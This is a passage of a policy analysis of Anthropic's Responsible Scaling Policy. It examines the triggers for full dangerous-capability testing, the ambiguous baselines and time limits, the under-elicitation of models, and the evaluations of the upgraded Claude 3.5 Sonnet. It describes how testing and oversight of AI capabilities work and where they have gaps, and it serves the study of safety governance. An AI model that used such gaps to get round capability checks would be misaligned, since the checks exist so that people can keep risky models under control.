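That would not necessarily have been a failure, because version 1.0 allowed a model to pass a warning level between rounds as long as the next round came before the danger point. A big jump on one test is a problem only if the danger point is closer than the sixfold buffer implies. But Anthropic later admitted that it could not confidently predict the buffer, and without a reliable buffer the fourfold interval has little to justify it. The coding result shows how much a relevant skill could improve within one interval,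 though it doesn't prove that the interval was too large. Anthropic had published no argument that a dangerous skill would improve more slowly.

The commenter also proposed, more mildly, that Anthropic make predictions that could be proved wrong. For example, it could promise to reconsider both its prediction method and its threshold if a model scored at least 10% higher on any dangerous-capability test than the company's main metric had predicted. Nobody outside Anthropic knew whether the company had expected the 64%. If it had, the fourfold rule was working as planned; otherwise, effective compute was a poor guide to that ability.

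This would have been a fairly small change, because version 1.0 already required Anthropic to forecast each model's capabilities before training, though the forecasts were internal and explicitly not binding. Publishing them would have let outsiders judge the metric by its record. The 10% figure would need some care, because a company that runs many tests will see some results beat their forecasts by luck. If each of ten independent tests had a 5% chance of beating its forecast by that much, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 40%.

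The replies in the discussion were mostly about overtrained models and the meaning of "effective compute", and left the objection largely unanswered. *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which Anthropic published on May 20, a month before Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out, mentions that an updated version of the policy was already in progress. So the surprise over the model can't have started the revision.

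### The round that finished three days late

In its first-year review of October 2024, Anthropic gave neither the model nor the date of the round that had finished three days late.

The evidence is mixed. If the round was the one in June, the next would have been due in September, and Anthropic would have been several weeks late by mid-October. This suggests a later round that it never described publicly. But according to the review, the most recent round replaced the five example tasks for autonomy with other tests, which fits the software-engineering problems that Anthropic used in June. On its page of policy updates in October, Anthropic also referred readers to earlier assessments of only two models, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

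Part of the problem was that "every 3 months" can refer to when a round starts or when it ends. A participant in the discussion of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* read version 1.0 as requiring each round to finish within three months of the end of the previous one. That deadline is awkward for a team that does not know how long the tests will take, and the participant guessed that it had caused the delay. Anthropic agreed that the definition was ambiguous.

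Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) treats the three-day delay as a procedural matter that posed minimal risk, because the tests still showed that the company's models were far enough from the thresholds.

The gaps in elicitation were more serious. Anthropic wrote in its review that there was a low risk it had substantially underestimated its models. A member of its Alignment Stress-Testing team, which looks for weaknesses in the company's own safety work, corrected this in the same online discussion, writing that there had been "significant under-elicitation" but that the models were so far from the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to push them over. Unlike the reassurance in the review, this one relies on the weakness of the 2024 models rather than the quality of the tests.

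## What "notably more capable" meant in the October 2024 policy

Anthropic put the new reassessment trigger in section 3.1 of version 2.0, a passage of about half a page. In it, Anthropic promised to test its models "routinely" to confirm that the ASL-2 Standard still suited them. Staff would begin with a preliminary assessment, to find out whether a model was notably more capable than "the last model that underwent a comprehensive assessment". A model met that standard if at least one of two conditions held:

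- Test clause: the model is notably better on automated tests in risk-relevant domains, which means an increase of 4x or more in effective compute.
- Calendar clause: six months' worth of finetuning and other elicitation methods have accumulated.

The Responsible Scaling Officer could order a comprehensive assessment even if neither condition held. For a model below the standard, "no further testing is necessary". Versions 2.1 and 2.2, which took effect in March and May 2025, have the same wording.

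Because either condition is enough, a model can count as "notably more capable" without being more capable. If Anthropic trains a small model seven months after its last comprehensive assessment, the calendar clause applies even if the new model is weaker than the one it replaces. This oddity is harmless because it leads to more testing.

### The comparison model

The baseline is the last model that Anthropic fully tested, which may not be the last one it released. If staff compared each model only with its immediate predecessor, Anthropic could release a series of modest updates that together exceeded 4x without any single update reaching that threshold.

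"Last" means most recent, though, and the most recently tested model may not be the strongest, because Anthropic offers Claude in several sizes. Suppose staff fully test a large model in January and a smaller, weaker one in March. The small model is now the baseline. This makes the test clause more cautious, because the next large model will be far above that baseline. It may make the calendar clause less cautious. Engineers have been finding better ways to use the large model since January, but if one clock covers all of Anthropic's models, it restarted in March. Section 3.1 doesn't specify whether each model has its own clock.

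It was also unclear which model was the baseline when version 2.0 took effect. Anthropic introduced the comprehensive assessment in that version and did not explain whether testing under version 1.0 counted as one. Presumably it did, because otherwise a new model would have had no baseline. But that baseline could have been either Claude 3 Opus, which went through the full protocol, or the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic tested more lightly.

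### The test clause

A computer can run and mark automated tests, so staff can repeat them easily. These tests leave out some of the most informative methods Anthropic used on Claude 3 Opus, such as trials with human participants. That is reasonable for a first check, but a skill that only a human expert can judge won't affect the result.

The numerical threshold in the clause matters more than the word "notably". A model that most users would call notably better still falls below the standard if the improvement is 3x in effective compute.

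The definition of effective compute is ambiguous. Anthropic referred to a model's improvement on "relevant task(s)", so a fourfold gain on one task might be enough to make a model "notably more capable", but the weighted average Anthropic planned to track could hide such a gain.

The definition is restricted to pretrained models, which seems to exclude post-training gains. The critique *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* reads it this way, and inserts "excluding post-training" when quoting Anthropic's summary of the rule. The calendar clause supports this reading, because Anthropic justified the clause by explaining that it had no metric for those gains. In an appendix, however, Anthropic used "effective training compute" in a wider sense that includes them.

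Practice could also differ from the definition, because the policy doesn't rule out running the automated tests on a finished model instead of a pretrained one. The scores would then include some of the benefit of finetuning.

### The calendar clause

Anthropic measures the six months in calendar time, regardless of how much work engineers have done. Six months without any improvements would meet the condition, but five months would not, even if a new technique had greatly increased the model's capabilities.

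Anthropic's footnote links to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), which proposes a unit for measuring such improvements called the compute-equivalent gain. The calculation is nearly the same as the performance method for effective compute, but applied to changes made after pretraining. An enhancement with a gain of 5x improves a model as much as five times the training compute would.

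Using results from other researchers' papers, they found that most of the enhancements they surveyed were equivalent to more than a 5x increase in training compute, and some to more than 20x. One team finetuned a small model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. On tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, it beat a model trained with about 20 times as much compute. Prompting a model to reason step by step was equivalent to more than 9x on many tests and required no training. A single technique introduced the day after a comprehensive assessment could therefore exceed the fourfold mark on some tests, and the calendar clause would not apply for another six months.

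The paper also shows why Anthropic might have hesitated to rely on such a number. Davidson and colleagues were not highly confident in the individual estimates, and the same enhancement could have very different effects in different subjects. Finetuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers gave a gain of more than 67x on hard mathematics problems but only about 5x on broader science tests. One extrapolated gain from combining that finetuning with a voting method was 1.2 million times, and they acknowledged that some of these estimates seemed implausibly high.

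Calendar time is a defensible substitute for a measure this unreliable, but Anthropic could have kept the six-month limit and also required full testing whenever a new technique raised scores on the automated tests by more than a set amount. A rough estimate would be enough for that purpose, since a false alarm would only lead to an extra round of testing.

### The officer's discretion

Under section 3.1, the Responsible Scaling Officer can add a comprehensive assessment but can't cancel one. When the policy came out, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Chief Science Officer, took over the role from Sam McCandlish, another co-founder and the Chief Technology Officer.

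Version 2.0 also makes the officer responsible for "judgment calls on policy interpretation", which could reduce testing. Where the text is unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic follows the judgment of the officer or the chief executive and aims to clarify the wording in the next update. Section 3.1 has several such ambiguities. An officer who decides that effective compute means a weighted average, or that one clock covers every model, in effect exempts some models from full testing.

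Anthropic included some checks on this power. Staff could report suspected breaches anonymously, and the company promised a way to bring complaints about the officer's own conduct to board members. It also planned to have an outside reviewer check, roughly once a year, whether it had followed its main procedures. But the policy required a written Capability Report only after a comprehensive assessment. Unless Anthropic kept good records of its preliminary assessments, a reviewer might have little to examine when the company had decided that full testing was unnecessary.

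The statement that "no further testing is necessary" applies to the capability thresholds. It does not cancel Anthropic's separate promise of specialised tests for cyberattack risks, before or after deployment. Anthropic had not yet set a threshold for those risks, and it did not tie the tests to the 4x figure.

### "Routinely" and "ideally"

Anthropic gave no interval for the preliminary assessments. It said only that they would happen "routinely", on new and existing models "as needed". This weakens the six-month limit, because passing it has no effect until somebody checks.

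In the discussion of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an Anthropic employee read the policy as requiring a comprehensive assessment at least every six months. The critic replied that if "routinely" means every two months, staff might check a model after 5.5 months, find it below the standard, and not check again until 7.5 months. The participants agreed that Anthropic surely intended six months as the limit, and the critic was mainly annoyed that the text did not commit the company to it. The critic was right about the text, and one more sentence would have fixed the problem.

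The deadline for finishing is also flexible, since testing and the decision that follows "should ideally be concluded within about a month" of a model meeting the standard. The three-day delay technically violated version 1.0, but under version 2.0 even a round of testing that took five or six weeks would be hard to call a breach.

### Versions 1.0 and 2.0 side by side

The table compares Anthropic's 2023 wording of the two rules with its 2024 wording. "Looser" means the 2024 wording would allow less or later testing than the 2023 wording.

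| | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 2.0 (2024) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| What staff measure | Effective compute, for example from loss on a test set; the definition includes finetuning | Effective compute of a pretrained model on automated, risk-relevant tests | Unclear: more relevant tests, but finetuning seems to be left out |
| Compute interval | 4x, explicitly including mid-training | 4x, with a plan to track it during pretraining | Looser: no explicit duty to run full tests mid-training |
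| Time interval | 3 months | 6 months | Looser |
| When the clock starts | Ambiguous: the start or end of the last round | Ambiguous: some point in the last comprehensive assessment | Unclear |
| When testing must end | Within the 3 months, on one reading | "Ideally" about a month after the trigger | Looser |
| Buffer before danger | Aim of 6x in effective compute | No figure; staff must show that the model is far enough below each threshold | Unclear |
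| Elicitation | Close to the best known techniques; a model counts as dangerous if extra work costing under 1% of training would make it so | Match a realistic attacker; at minimum, basic finetuning | Unclear |
| Who can order extra tests | Nobody named | The Responsible Scaling Officer | Tighter |
| Who judges the results | Staff apply test thresholds that the board approved in advance | The chief executive and the officer, who inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before deployment | Looser |
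| Link to release | None in the timing rule | For a model that meets the trigger, a report with a recommendation on deployment | Tighter |

The buffer is difficult to classify because Anthropic had never shown that it could achieve the old figure. Version 2.0 replaces that figure with a requirement that staff show a model is unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". Anthropic explained that this accounts for the possibility that someone steals or finetunes the model in the months after testing. If staff forecast the advances in those months well, the requirement protects against the gains that the test clause leaves out. Anthropic admitted that such forecasts are very difficult.

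Version 2.0's summary of changes describes the old elicitation rule as "using 1% of compute for elicitation", although the 1% was never a testing budget. Davidson and colleagues estimate that finetuning for most of the enhancements they surveyed cost less than 1% as much as the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. However, finetuning on scientific papers, which brought one of the largest gains, cost about 10%. A realistic attacker might be able to afford that for a cheap model but not for an expensive one, so the new wording could be stricter or weaker than the old rule, depending on which attacker the testers imagine.

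Under version 1.0, Anthropic allowed testers to spend up to about $1,000 on computing per attempt at each autonomy task, roughly the cost of a human expert for eight hours. Version 2.0 has no such figure, so an outsider can't easily tell whether the testers tried hard enough.

### How much a model could improve between tests

The change from three months to six is easier to judge if the months are converted into progress at Anthropic's estimated rate of 35x a year (4.2x from compute, 2.8x from algorithms and 3x from post-training enhancements). The calculation below uses that estimate but was not published by Anthropic. It assumes that progress is smooth, that the three factors multiply, and that Claude models improve at the industry's average pace for 2018 to early 2024.

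| Gains counted | Growth in a year | Growth in 3 months | Growth in 6 months | Time to reach 4x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and algorithms only | 11.8x | 1.9x | 3.4x | 6.75 months |
| Post-training enhancements as well | 35x | 2.4x | 5.9x | 4.7 months |

Under version 1.0, the three-month limit came first unless effective compute grew by more than 256x a year, so a model could improve by about 2.4x before the next round of evaluations was due.

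Under version 2.0, both conditions are met after six months if the tests measure growth of 16x a year. If the tests miss post-training gains, they measure 11.8x a year, and the calendar clause applies first, when the model has improved 3.4x by the tests' measure but 5.9x in total. If the tests capture all gains, they measure 35x a year, and the test clause applies after 4.7 months, at 4x. In both cases, the new rule allows more improvement between tests than the old one did, and it is stricter when the tests capture more of the gains.

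A month of testing at the same pace of improvement would multiply the total by about 1.34, bringing it to 5.4x if the test clause applied first, or 8x if the calendar clause did. The old sixfold buffer would have been just large enough for the 5.4x case but too small for the 8x case. If preliminary assessments happened only at 5.5 and 7.5 months, as in the critic's example, and the tests missed post-training gains, the total would reach about 12x by the time staff finished.

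The factor of 3 for post-training is the least certain input, and the critic in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* thought it might be too high. With a factor of 2, a model improves by 2.2x in three months and 4.9x in six. With a factor of 5, it improves by 2.8x and 7.7x. The comparison between the two rules barely depends on this choice, because doubling the interval squares the improvement whatever the growth rate.

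The assumption of smooth progress matters more. Models improve in jumps, and a much larger pretrained model can pass 4x in one step, in which case both versions require full testing. Between jumps, most of the improvement comes from post-training. If post-training is the only source of gains, at 3x a year, a model improves by about 1.3x in three months and 1.7x in six, so waiting six months looks fairly safe during these periods.

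It looks much less safe if progress speeds up. In version 2.0, Anthropic set a capability threshold for AI systems that accelerate AI research so much that effective compute grows by about 1,000x in a year. At that pace, effective compute would grow 5.6x in three months and about 32x in six. The test clause would adapt, since a 4x gain would take only about ten weeks if the tests captured all of it, but the calendar clause's interval would stay the same.

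### Two borderline models

Two invented models show how much the result depends on the wording and the baseline.

Suppose Anthropic continues to train a model on many biology papers. Compared with the last fully tested model, the new one has gained the equivalent of 12x compute in biology and 1.5x in coding and general science. In the weighted average, biology counts for 20% and the other two subjects together count for 80%. Anthropic also released a model between these two without fully testing it, and that model had already gained 6x in biology and 1.2x in the other subjects.

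| Baseline | Weighted average | Biology alone |
|---|---|---|
| Last fully tested model (correct) | 2.3x | 12x |
| Previous release (incorrect) | 1.4x | 2x |

Only one of the four results is above 4x. With the weighted average, the test clause does not apply, and would not unless the biology gain exceeded 200x. If a large gain on a single relevant task is enough, the clause applies, but only if staff use the correct baseline. If the clause does not apply, Anthropic must fully test the model only if the officer steps in or six months have passed. The officer would have good reason to step in if they saw the biology scores separately, but might not if they saw only the average.

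A rule that required full testing whenever any one subject passed 4x would catch this model. It would also cause more false alarms, because staff would be watching several noisy scores instead of one. Those extra false alarms seem acceptable in a policy about catastrophic misuse, at least for the few subjects closest to weapons.

Anthropic updates the other invented model every month, and each update is a 1.35x improvement, close to the industry average. Compared with the last fully tested model, the updates reach 1.35x, 1.8x, 2.5x, 3.3x and 4.5x, so the fifth triggers a comprehensive assessment. If staff instead compared each update with the one before, every result would be 1.35x and the test clause would never apply, even though the model would improve by more than 36x in a year. If they also restarted the six-month clock with each release, the calendar clause would never apply either.

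Now suppose all of these gains come from finetuning and better tools, and the pretrained model never changes. Its effective compute, on the strict definition, stays at 1x, so the test clause never applies, even with the correct baseline. The calendar clause requires full testing after six months, when the model has improved by about 6x.

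## The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a test of both rules

Version 2.0 of the policy was a week old when Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on October 22, 2024. The new model had the same name as the one from June, and according to Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum*, the training data of both ran to April 2024. But the October model was much better at some kinds of work, especially programming, and it had a new skill called computer use, which let it operate a computer by looking at screenshots and issuing mouse and keyboard commands.

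The unchanged name annoyed people who follow the field. In *Claude Sonnet 3.5.1 and Haiku 3.5*, the AI blogger thezvi made up a version number to tell the new model from the old one, and quoted the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky asking why Anthropic hadn't called the new one 3.6. Sam McAllister of Anthropic replied that developers could go by the dates in the models' technical names, and that the company hadn't wanted to add "another confusing decimal". The name doesn't affect the reassessment trigger, because the preliminary assessment covers both new and existing models.

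### The same two models on different tests

The size of the improvement depends heavily on the test. The scores below come from Anthropic, but the last column is a rough calculation that Anthropic did not publish.

| Test | Claude 3 Opus | June model | October model | October gain, if the June gain was worth 4x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing real software problems (SWE-bench Verified) | 22.2% | 33.4% | 49.0% | 6.9x |
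| Agentic coding (internal) | 38% | 64% | 78% | 2.1x |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 60.1% | 71.1% | 78.3% | 2.5x |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 50.4% | 59.4% | 65.0% | 2.4x |
| General knowledge (MMLU, five examples and step-by-step reasoning) | 88.2% | 90.4% | 90.5% | 1.1x |

Anthropic had said that the June model was less than 4x above Opus. The calculation is based on the assumptions that the June gain was worth exactly 4x on every test and that each further fourfold increase in compute would add the same number of points. In mathematics, for example, the June model scored 11.0 points higher than Opus, and the October model gained another 7.2. The second gain is about 0.65 of the first, which corresponds to a compute multiple of 4^0.65, or roughly 2.5x.

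On these assumptions, the upgrade corresponds to an effective-compute multiple between 1.1x and 6.9x, with an average of about 2.5x. The real figure could be quite different, since these scores belong to finetuned products and Anthropic's definition applies to pretrained models. The two coding evaluations are very similar, since both require the model to edit a real codebase and pass tests it can't see, yet one gives a multiple three times as large as the other. The choice of evaluations therefore matters as much with real scores as with invented ones.

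The general-knowledge score barely moved, partly because it was already near the top of the scale. On MMLU Pro, a harder version of the same test, the score rose from 75.1% to 78.0%. Small gains near the top can also eliminate a large share of the remaining failures. On short programming problems, the October model improved from 92.0% to 93.7%, which eliminated about a fifth of them. The 15.6-point gain on SWE-bench Verified eliminated only slightly more, about 23%. The model scored the same as before on reading charts and slightly worse on answering questions about scanned documents.

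People who chatted with both models saw a smaller difference in coding than the benchmarks showed. They preferred the October model's coding in 52% of comparisons, where 50% would be a tie, and its work with documents in 61%. The coding benchmarks involve long tasks in which the model has to find and correct its own mistakes, so they detect improvements that someone asking for a short piece of code might never notice.

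Computer use is even harder to fit into a single multiple. The October model completed 14.9% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of ordinary work with desktop and web applications, compared with about 72% for people. Anthropic gives no score for the June model for comparison. A new skill adds nothing to the multiple until someone builds a test for it and includes the score in the average.

The model's success rate on OSWorld also rose from 14.9% to 22% without any retraining, when Anthropic improved the prompt and allowed 50 steps instead of 15. The calendar clause is meant to cover this kind of gain.

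The whole upgrade may belong in that category. The shared cutoff, the flat score in general knowledge and the large gains on agentic tasks are what one would expect if Anthropic had finetuned June's pretrained model better. Anthropic did not say whether it had, and the evidence is only suggestive, since a company can train two models on data with the same cutoff. One user whom thezvi quotes guessed from early conversations that the two models were "like different forks". If they share a pretrained model, the upgrade has 1x the effective compute of the June model on the strict definition, regardless of its benchmark scores.

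### How large the gain was in risky skills

Most of these benchmarks have little to do with catastrophic harm. The best public evidence on more relevant skills comes from the US and UK AI Safety Institutes, which tested the model before its release. In their joint report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) compare it with the June model and two OpenAI models.

The UK institute set 47 hacking challenges and gave each model ten attempts at each. The October model solved 90% of the 29 challenges that a technically skilled person without security training might solve, and the June model solved 82%. On the 14 that required the skills of a cybersecurity apprentice, the October model solved 36% and the June model 29%, a difference of one challenge. The clearest gain was in exploiting known types of weakness at the easier level, where the score rose from 59% to 82%, or four more challenges out of 17.

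The US institute used Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from professional hacking competitions. The October model solved 13 of them at least once in ten attempts, one fewer than the best comparison model. Its average success rate per attempt was 26.5%, against 25.3% for the June model. Each rate has a margin of error of about 6.5 points either way, mainly because of the choice of challenges, which was the same for both models. Comparing the models challenge by challenge removes that uncertainty. Calculated this way from the published results, the gain is about 1.3 points with a standard error of about 1.5, which is still indistinguishable from zero.

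The two institutes also tested skills that matter for AI research. On nine machine-learning tasks, where 0% means no improvement on a simple starting solution and 100% means matching the best human result, the October model averaged 57% and the best comparison model 48%. The gain over the June model was not statistically significant. In the UK institute's software engineering tests, the October model scored 66% and the best comparison model 64%.

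In biology, the US institute tested the models with multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. With software tools, the October model did better than the comparison models at interpreting DNA and protein sequences, and slightly better than human experts. It still scored well below the experts on laboratory protocols and on planning how to clone genes. These questions did not cover biological weapons. The UK institute kept its biology findings private.

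These results suggest a modest improvement in risky skills, much smaller than the gain on SWE-bench Verified. They support Anthropic's decision not to treat the model as a major advance, at least in hacking. But the evidence is limited because US AISI and UK AISI had the model for only a short time and used few difficult challenges. Both institutes warn that users would probably find ways to get better performance from it.

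### What Anthropic tested and what it left out

Anthropic reports that it ran "comprehensive safety evaluations" on the model before release. The tests covered the same areas as in June (weapons of mass destruction, hacking and autonomous software engineering), and staff also tested the model's weapons-related abilities manually. METR also assessed the model independently.

Anthropic found that the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet had stronger capabilities in every risk domain but concluded that the model did not need ASL-3 safeguards. It then wrote that the upgraded Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model released with it, "did not trigger the full evaluation protocol".

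These statements can all be true because "comprehensive safety evaluations" is an ordinary description, while a comprehensive assessment is a defined procedure. The table compares that procedure's requirements with what Anthropic published about the October tests.

| Requirement of a comprehensive assessment | What the addendum reports |
|---|---|
| Map the likely threats | "Improved threat models", with an explanation only for computer use |
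| Test for the necessary skills | The kinds of test and a general conclusion, but no scores or warning levels |
| Draw out the model's full ability | Stronger elicitation than before, without details; no mention of testing a version without safety training |
| Forecast gains before the next round | Nothing |
| Write a Capability Report for the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Nothing |

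Anthropic may have done some of this work internally, and it has good reason not to publish details of weapons tests. But a reader can't tell how close the October testing came to a full assessment.

Anthropic explained in more detail why computer use did not change its assessment. For weapons of mass destruction, it argued that operating a computer adds little unless the model also has the necessary knowledge and skills. In cybersecurity, computer use might help novices run existing tools, but Anthropic believed that people who needed such help would lack the other knowledge required for an extreme attack. For autonomy, it doubted that using a screen and mouse was a necessary step toward the kind of software engineering it was testing. These arguments are plausible for a model that failed most OSWorld tasks. Anthropic called its reasoning preliminary and said it would do more research as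 the skill improved.

The October addendum's most important omission is the reason the trigger did not apply. It doesn't mention effective compute, the 4x threshold or the six-month limit, so nobody outside Anthropic can tell which conditions the company checked or what baseline it used. In June, Anthropic had at least stated that the original model was below the 4x threshold.

It isn't clear which version of the policy the statement refers to. The addendum cites version 2.0, but "full evaluation protocol" is the phrase Anthropic had used in June, under version 1.0. This is probably because staff did most of the testing before version 2.0 took effect, since a full assessment takes about a month and the model came out only a week later. The release date was almost certainly October 22, which is in the model's technical name. US AISI and UK AISI also give that date, but in one passage they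 give October 10, which would put the release under version 1.0.

### Applying the test clause

If the June model was the baseline, the October model was probably below 4x. The average in the calculation above was 2.5x, and it assumed the largest June gain that Anthropic's statement allowed. Four months of industry-wide progress at the estimated 35x a year would also be below 4x, at about 3.3x, or 2.3x without post-training enhancements.

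The answer could change if the baseline was Claude 3 Opus, because the gains from both releases would be combined. In the benchmark calculation, the October step was on average about 0.65 times the size of the June step on a logarithmic scale. On that basis, the October model would be more than 4x above Opus if the June step was more than about 2.3x. Anthropic said only that the June step was below 4x.

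The industry-wide estimate also puts the model above the 4x limit when Opus is the baseline. Seven months of progress at that pace is about 8x, or 4.2x without post-training enhancements. Neither calculation shows that the model passed 4x, because Claude models may not have improved at the average rate and the strict definition may exclude most of the gain. But both show that the choice of baseline matters as much as the model's scores.

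The compute condition in version 1.0 has the same baseline problem, but it could have given a different result. A better-finetuned version of the June model could have counted as more than 1x in effective compute under the 2023 definition, unless Anthropic measured effective compute by prediction loss.

### Applying the calendar clause

The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in October, more than seven months after Claude 3 Opus. If Opus was the last model to go through a comprehensive assessment, the calendar clause applied and Anthropic should have tested the new model fully. If Anthropic counted a later round of tests as a comprehensive assessment, the clause probably did not apply.

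There is some support for Opus, which Anthropic still named in June 2024 as the model that had gone through the full protocol. Anthropic published a separate report on the Opus tests in May, but the March model card already described them, so the six months would have ended by September.

A later round has better support. Anthropic said in its first-year review that this round was three days late, so the policy evidently required it. The review also mentions an "internal Capability Report" that disclosed weaknesses in elicitation. Version 2.0 of the policy uses that name for the report on a comprehensive assessment, which suggests that Anthropic already regarded some of its earlier testing as equivalent to a comprehensive assessment.

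However, the review doesn't date that report or name the model it covered. Anthropic's page of policy updates calls the tests of Claude 3 Opus and the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet "capability assessments", but in version 2.0 that term covers both the preliminary and the comprehensive stage. So Anthropic's published statements don't establish which round of tests started the six-month clock.

The table applies each version's time limit to the three possibilities. The September date in the last row assumes that Anthropic finished an unpublished round about three months after the June one.

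| Last full round of tests | Version 1.0, if it had stayed in force | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, March 2024 | Next round overdue since June | Clause met since September |
| First Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | Next round overdue since September | Clause not met until December |
| Unpublished round, September 2024 | Next round due in December | Clause not met until March 2025 |

In the first row, both versions required full testing by the time of the October release, so Anthropic's statement that the model did not trigger it would be wrong under version 2.0. In the second row, only the old version required a new round of testing.

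The third row is the most likely, because without a round of testing after June Anthropic would have missed a second deadline, which it does not mention in its review. If Anthropic finished a round in September, neither version required another before the release. Version 1.0 would have required the next round about two months after the release. Under version 2.0, Anthropic could wait about five months to begin and would ideally finish about a month later.

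The Responsible Scaling Officer could have ordered a comprehensive assessment in any of these cases. Nothing Anthropic published about the model indicates that he did.

### Whether the trigger was too loose

*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, the main online critique of version 2.0, appeared a week before the model and so could not use it as an example. The review by thezvi discusses the name, computer use and the security problems users found on the first day, but not the reassessment trigger. The case against the trigger naturally extends the complaint readers made in June. For the second time in four months, Anthropic had released a model with a large gain in agentic coding and stronger abilities in areas relevant to catastrophic risk, and had said that its policy did not require a full test, and this time the model could also operate a computer.

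The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet is weak evidence that Anthropic loosened the trigger in October 2024. Both versions used the same fourfold threshold, so the model's coding gains are more relevant to whether 4x was ever a good choice than to the revision. The only clear loosening was the longer time limit, and its effect on this model depends on an assessment date that Anthropic hasn't published.

Anthropic, two government institutes and METR all tested the model, and none of the published results suggest that it was close to needing stronger safeguards. The case is therefore about what Anthropic was obliged to do, and doesn't show that a dangerous model went untested. Anthropic was also not entirely free of an obligation to test, because it had promised several governments that it would do targeted testing before major releases.

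The obligation still matters because a company can shorten or skip voluntary tests when a competitor is about to release something better. When a model meets the trigger, Anthropic must also do more than test it, including giving the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust a written case before deployment. Anthropic has not said whether it did so for the October model.

Anthropic tested both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet because it was about to release them, even though it said that neither had met the trigger. A rule requiring at least a fixed set of tests before every major release would have matched what the company was already doing. However, *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* points out that testing before a release delays the product and gives the company a reason to rush the tests. Keeping the required set short and automated would reduce that pressure.

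## Whether the new standard loosened the trigger

People who say that Anthropic loosened the trigger in October 2024 can mean that the company gave itself more time between full tests, that the new wording commits it to less, that judgment replaced measurable conditions, or that outsiders can't check what it does. Different people made these charges, and each charge needs different evidence. Some of the best-known criticism was partly about other parts of the policy.

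### The longer interval

Anthropic's changelog records that the time limit grew from three months to six. Zach Stein-Perlman, who wrote *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* and compared the safety commitments of different AI companies, called the new schedule weaker than the original.

The time between rounds of testing may have more than doubled. On one reading of version 1.0, each round had to finish within three months of the end of the last one. Under version 2.0, staff begin after six months and "ideally" finish about a month later. If the six months are counted from the end of the last round, the gap between finished rounds grows from three months to about seven. Over two years, Anthropic would finish three rounds instead of eight, unless a model passed the fourfold threshold for effective compute sooner.

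Anthropic's defence is that the three-month schedule made its teams favour frequent tests over thorough ones and over work on better methods. If so, the longer interval could make the company safer. Suppose a hurried round has a 50% chance of revealing a dangerous ability and a thorough round has a 90% chance. Two hurried rounds would together reveal it 75% of the time if their failures were unrelated, but they would often fail for the same reason, such as poor prompting, so the combined chance would be lower. The hurried schedule's one advantage is that it can reveal the ability three months earlier.

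The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic published little evidence for it. The changelog covers it in one sentence. The first-year review adds that one round of testing finished three days late and that some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques. Anthropic did not publish how many rounds it had run, how long each took, or which improvements its teams had put off.

The history of the elicitation problem also fits the argument poorly. Stein-Perlman quotes an Anthropic report on the tests of Claude 3 Opus, in which the testers expected they had "substantially under-elicited capabilities from the model". They thought their prompting and scaffolding were probably far from optimal, especially in the weapons tests. Opus was the first model to go through the full protocol, so a long series of quarterly rounds can't have caused the weak elicitation. Anthropic conceded in the model card that more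 time would have helped, but a first attempt at difficult tests, just before a major release, could run short of time under any schedule.

Two later sources give the defence some support. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by the person who led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, describes some of the old requirements as "distorting our safety efforts", though the complaint is about the policy in general. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies, credits Anthropic in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* with solid tests of autonomous research and of scheming, and with strong elicitation. One would expect this if the teams had used the extra time well, but by then they had also had almost two more years of practice, so the improvement may have had little to do with the interval.

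In 2024, Stein-Perlman wrote that the six-month testing interval "seems fine for now". He was concerned about a later time, when models would be closer to dangerous and progress would be faster. He thought a test within the last six months that found a company's models outside the safety buffer would then be little comfort, and that people should want the final model tested before release, despite the delay.

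Version 2.0 had no rule for shortening the time limit as models approached a threshold. The Responsible Scaling Officer could order extra tests, but didn't have to. In February 2026, while the six-month limit still applied, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out with confidence that its models had reached one of the AI research thresholds. This is close to the situation Stein-Perlman had worried about, so his objection to the interval was stronger when Anthropic retired the rule than when it introduced it.

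Anthropic's explanation also doesn't account for all of the change. Frequent testing is a burden when each round takes a month of skilled work, but the preliminary assessment relies on automated tests, which are much easier to repeat. Anthropic promised only to test "routinely", though it could have promised to run this assessment every month or every quarter without overburdening its staff.

### What "routinely" commits Anthropic to

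Stein-Perlman wanted Anthropic to promise a comprehensive assessment at least every six months. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, found the request puzzling because he thought the policy already promised this. Stein-Perlman replied with the example of a company that checks its model at 5.5 months and again at 7.5 months.

Another participant pointed to a different gap. They thought the revision was meant to set when a round starts instead of when it ends. They found this very reasonable, but concluded that Anthropic couldn't quite claim to do a full assessment every six months. They thought the vagueness of "routinely" was a drafting accident.

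The start-or-finish gap adds about a month and seems deliberate. The gap left by "routinely" could be any length. In Stein-Perlman's example, the two gaps together mean that the round ends about eight and a half months after the previous one.

The text supports Hubinger's reading more than the discussion brought out. Under section 3.2 of version 2.0, the month allowed for testing starts when a model *reaches* the "notably more capable" standard. Under the calendar clause, that happens at six months, whether or not anyone has checked. A company that first checks at 7.5 months has therefore already missed the target of finishing at about seven months. But because this is only a target, the text supports a six-month schedule as an aim rather than a commitment.

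The participants agreed about what Anthropic intended, but not about whether it had made a promise. Stein-Perlman invited Hubinger to state directly that Anthropic would do a comprehensive assessment at least every six months until it next changed the policy. Hubinger's next reply was about another topic.

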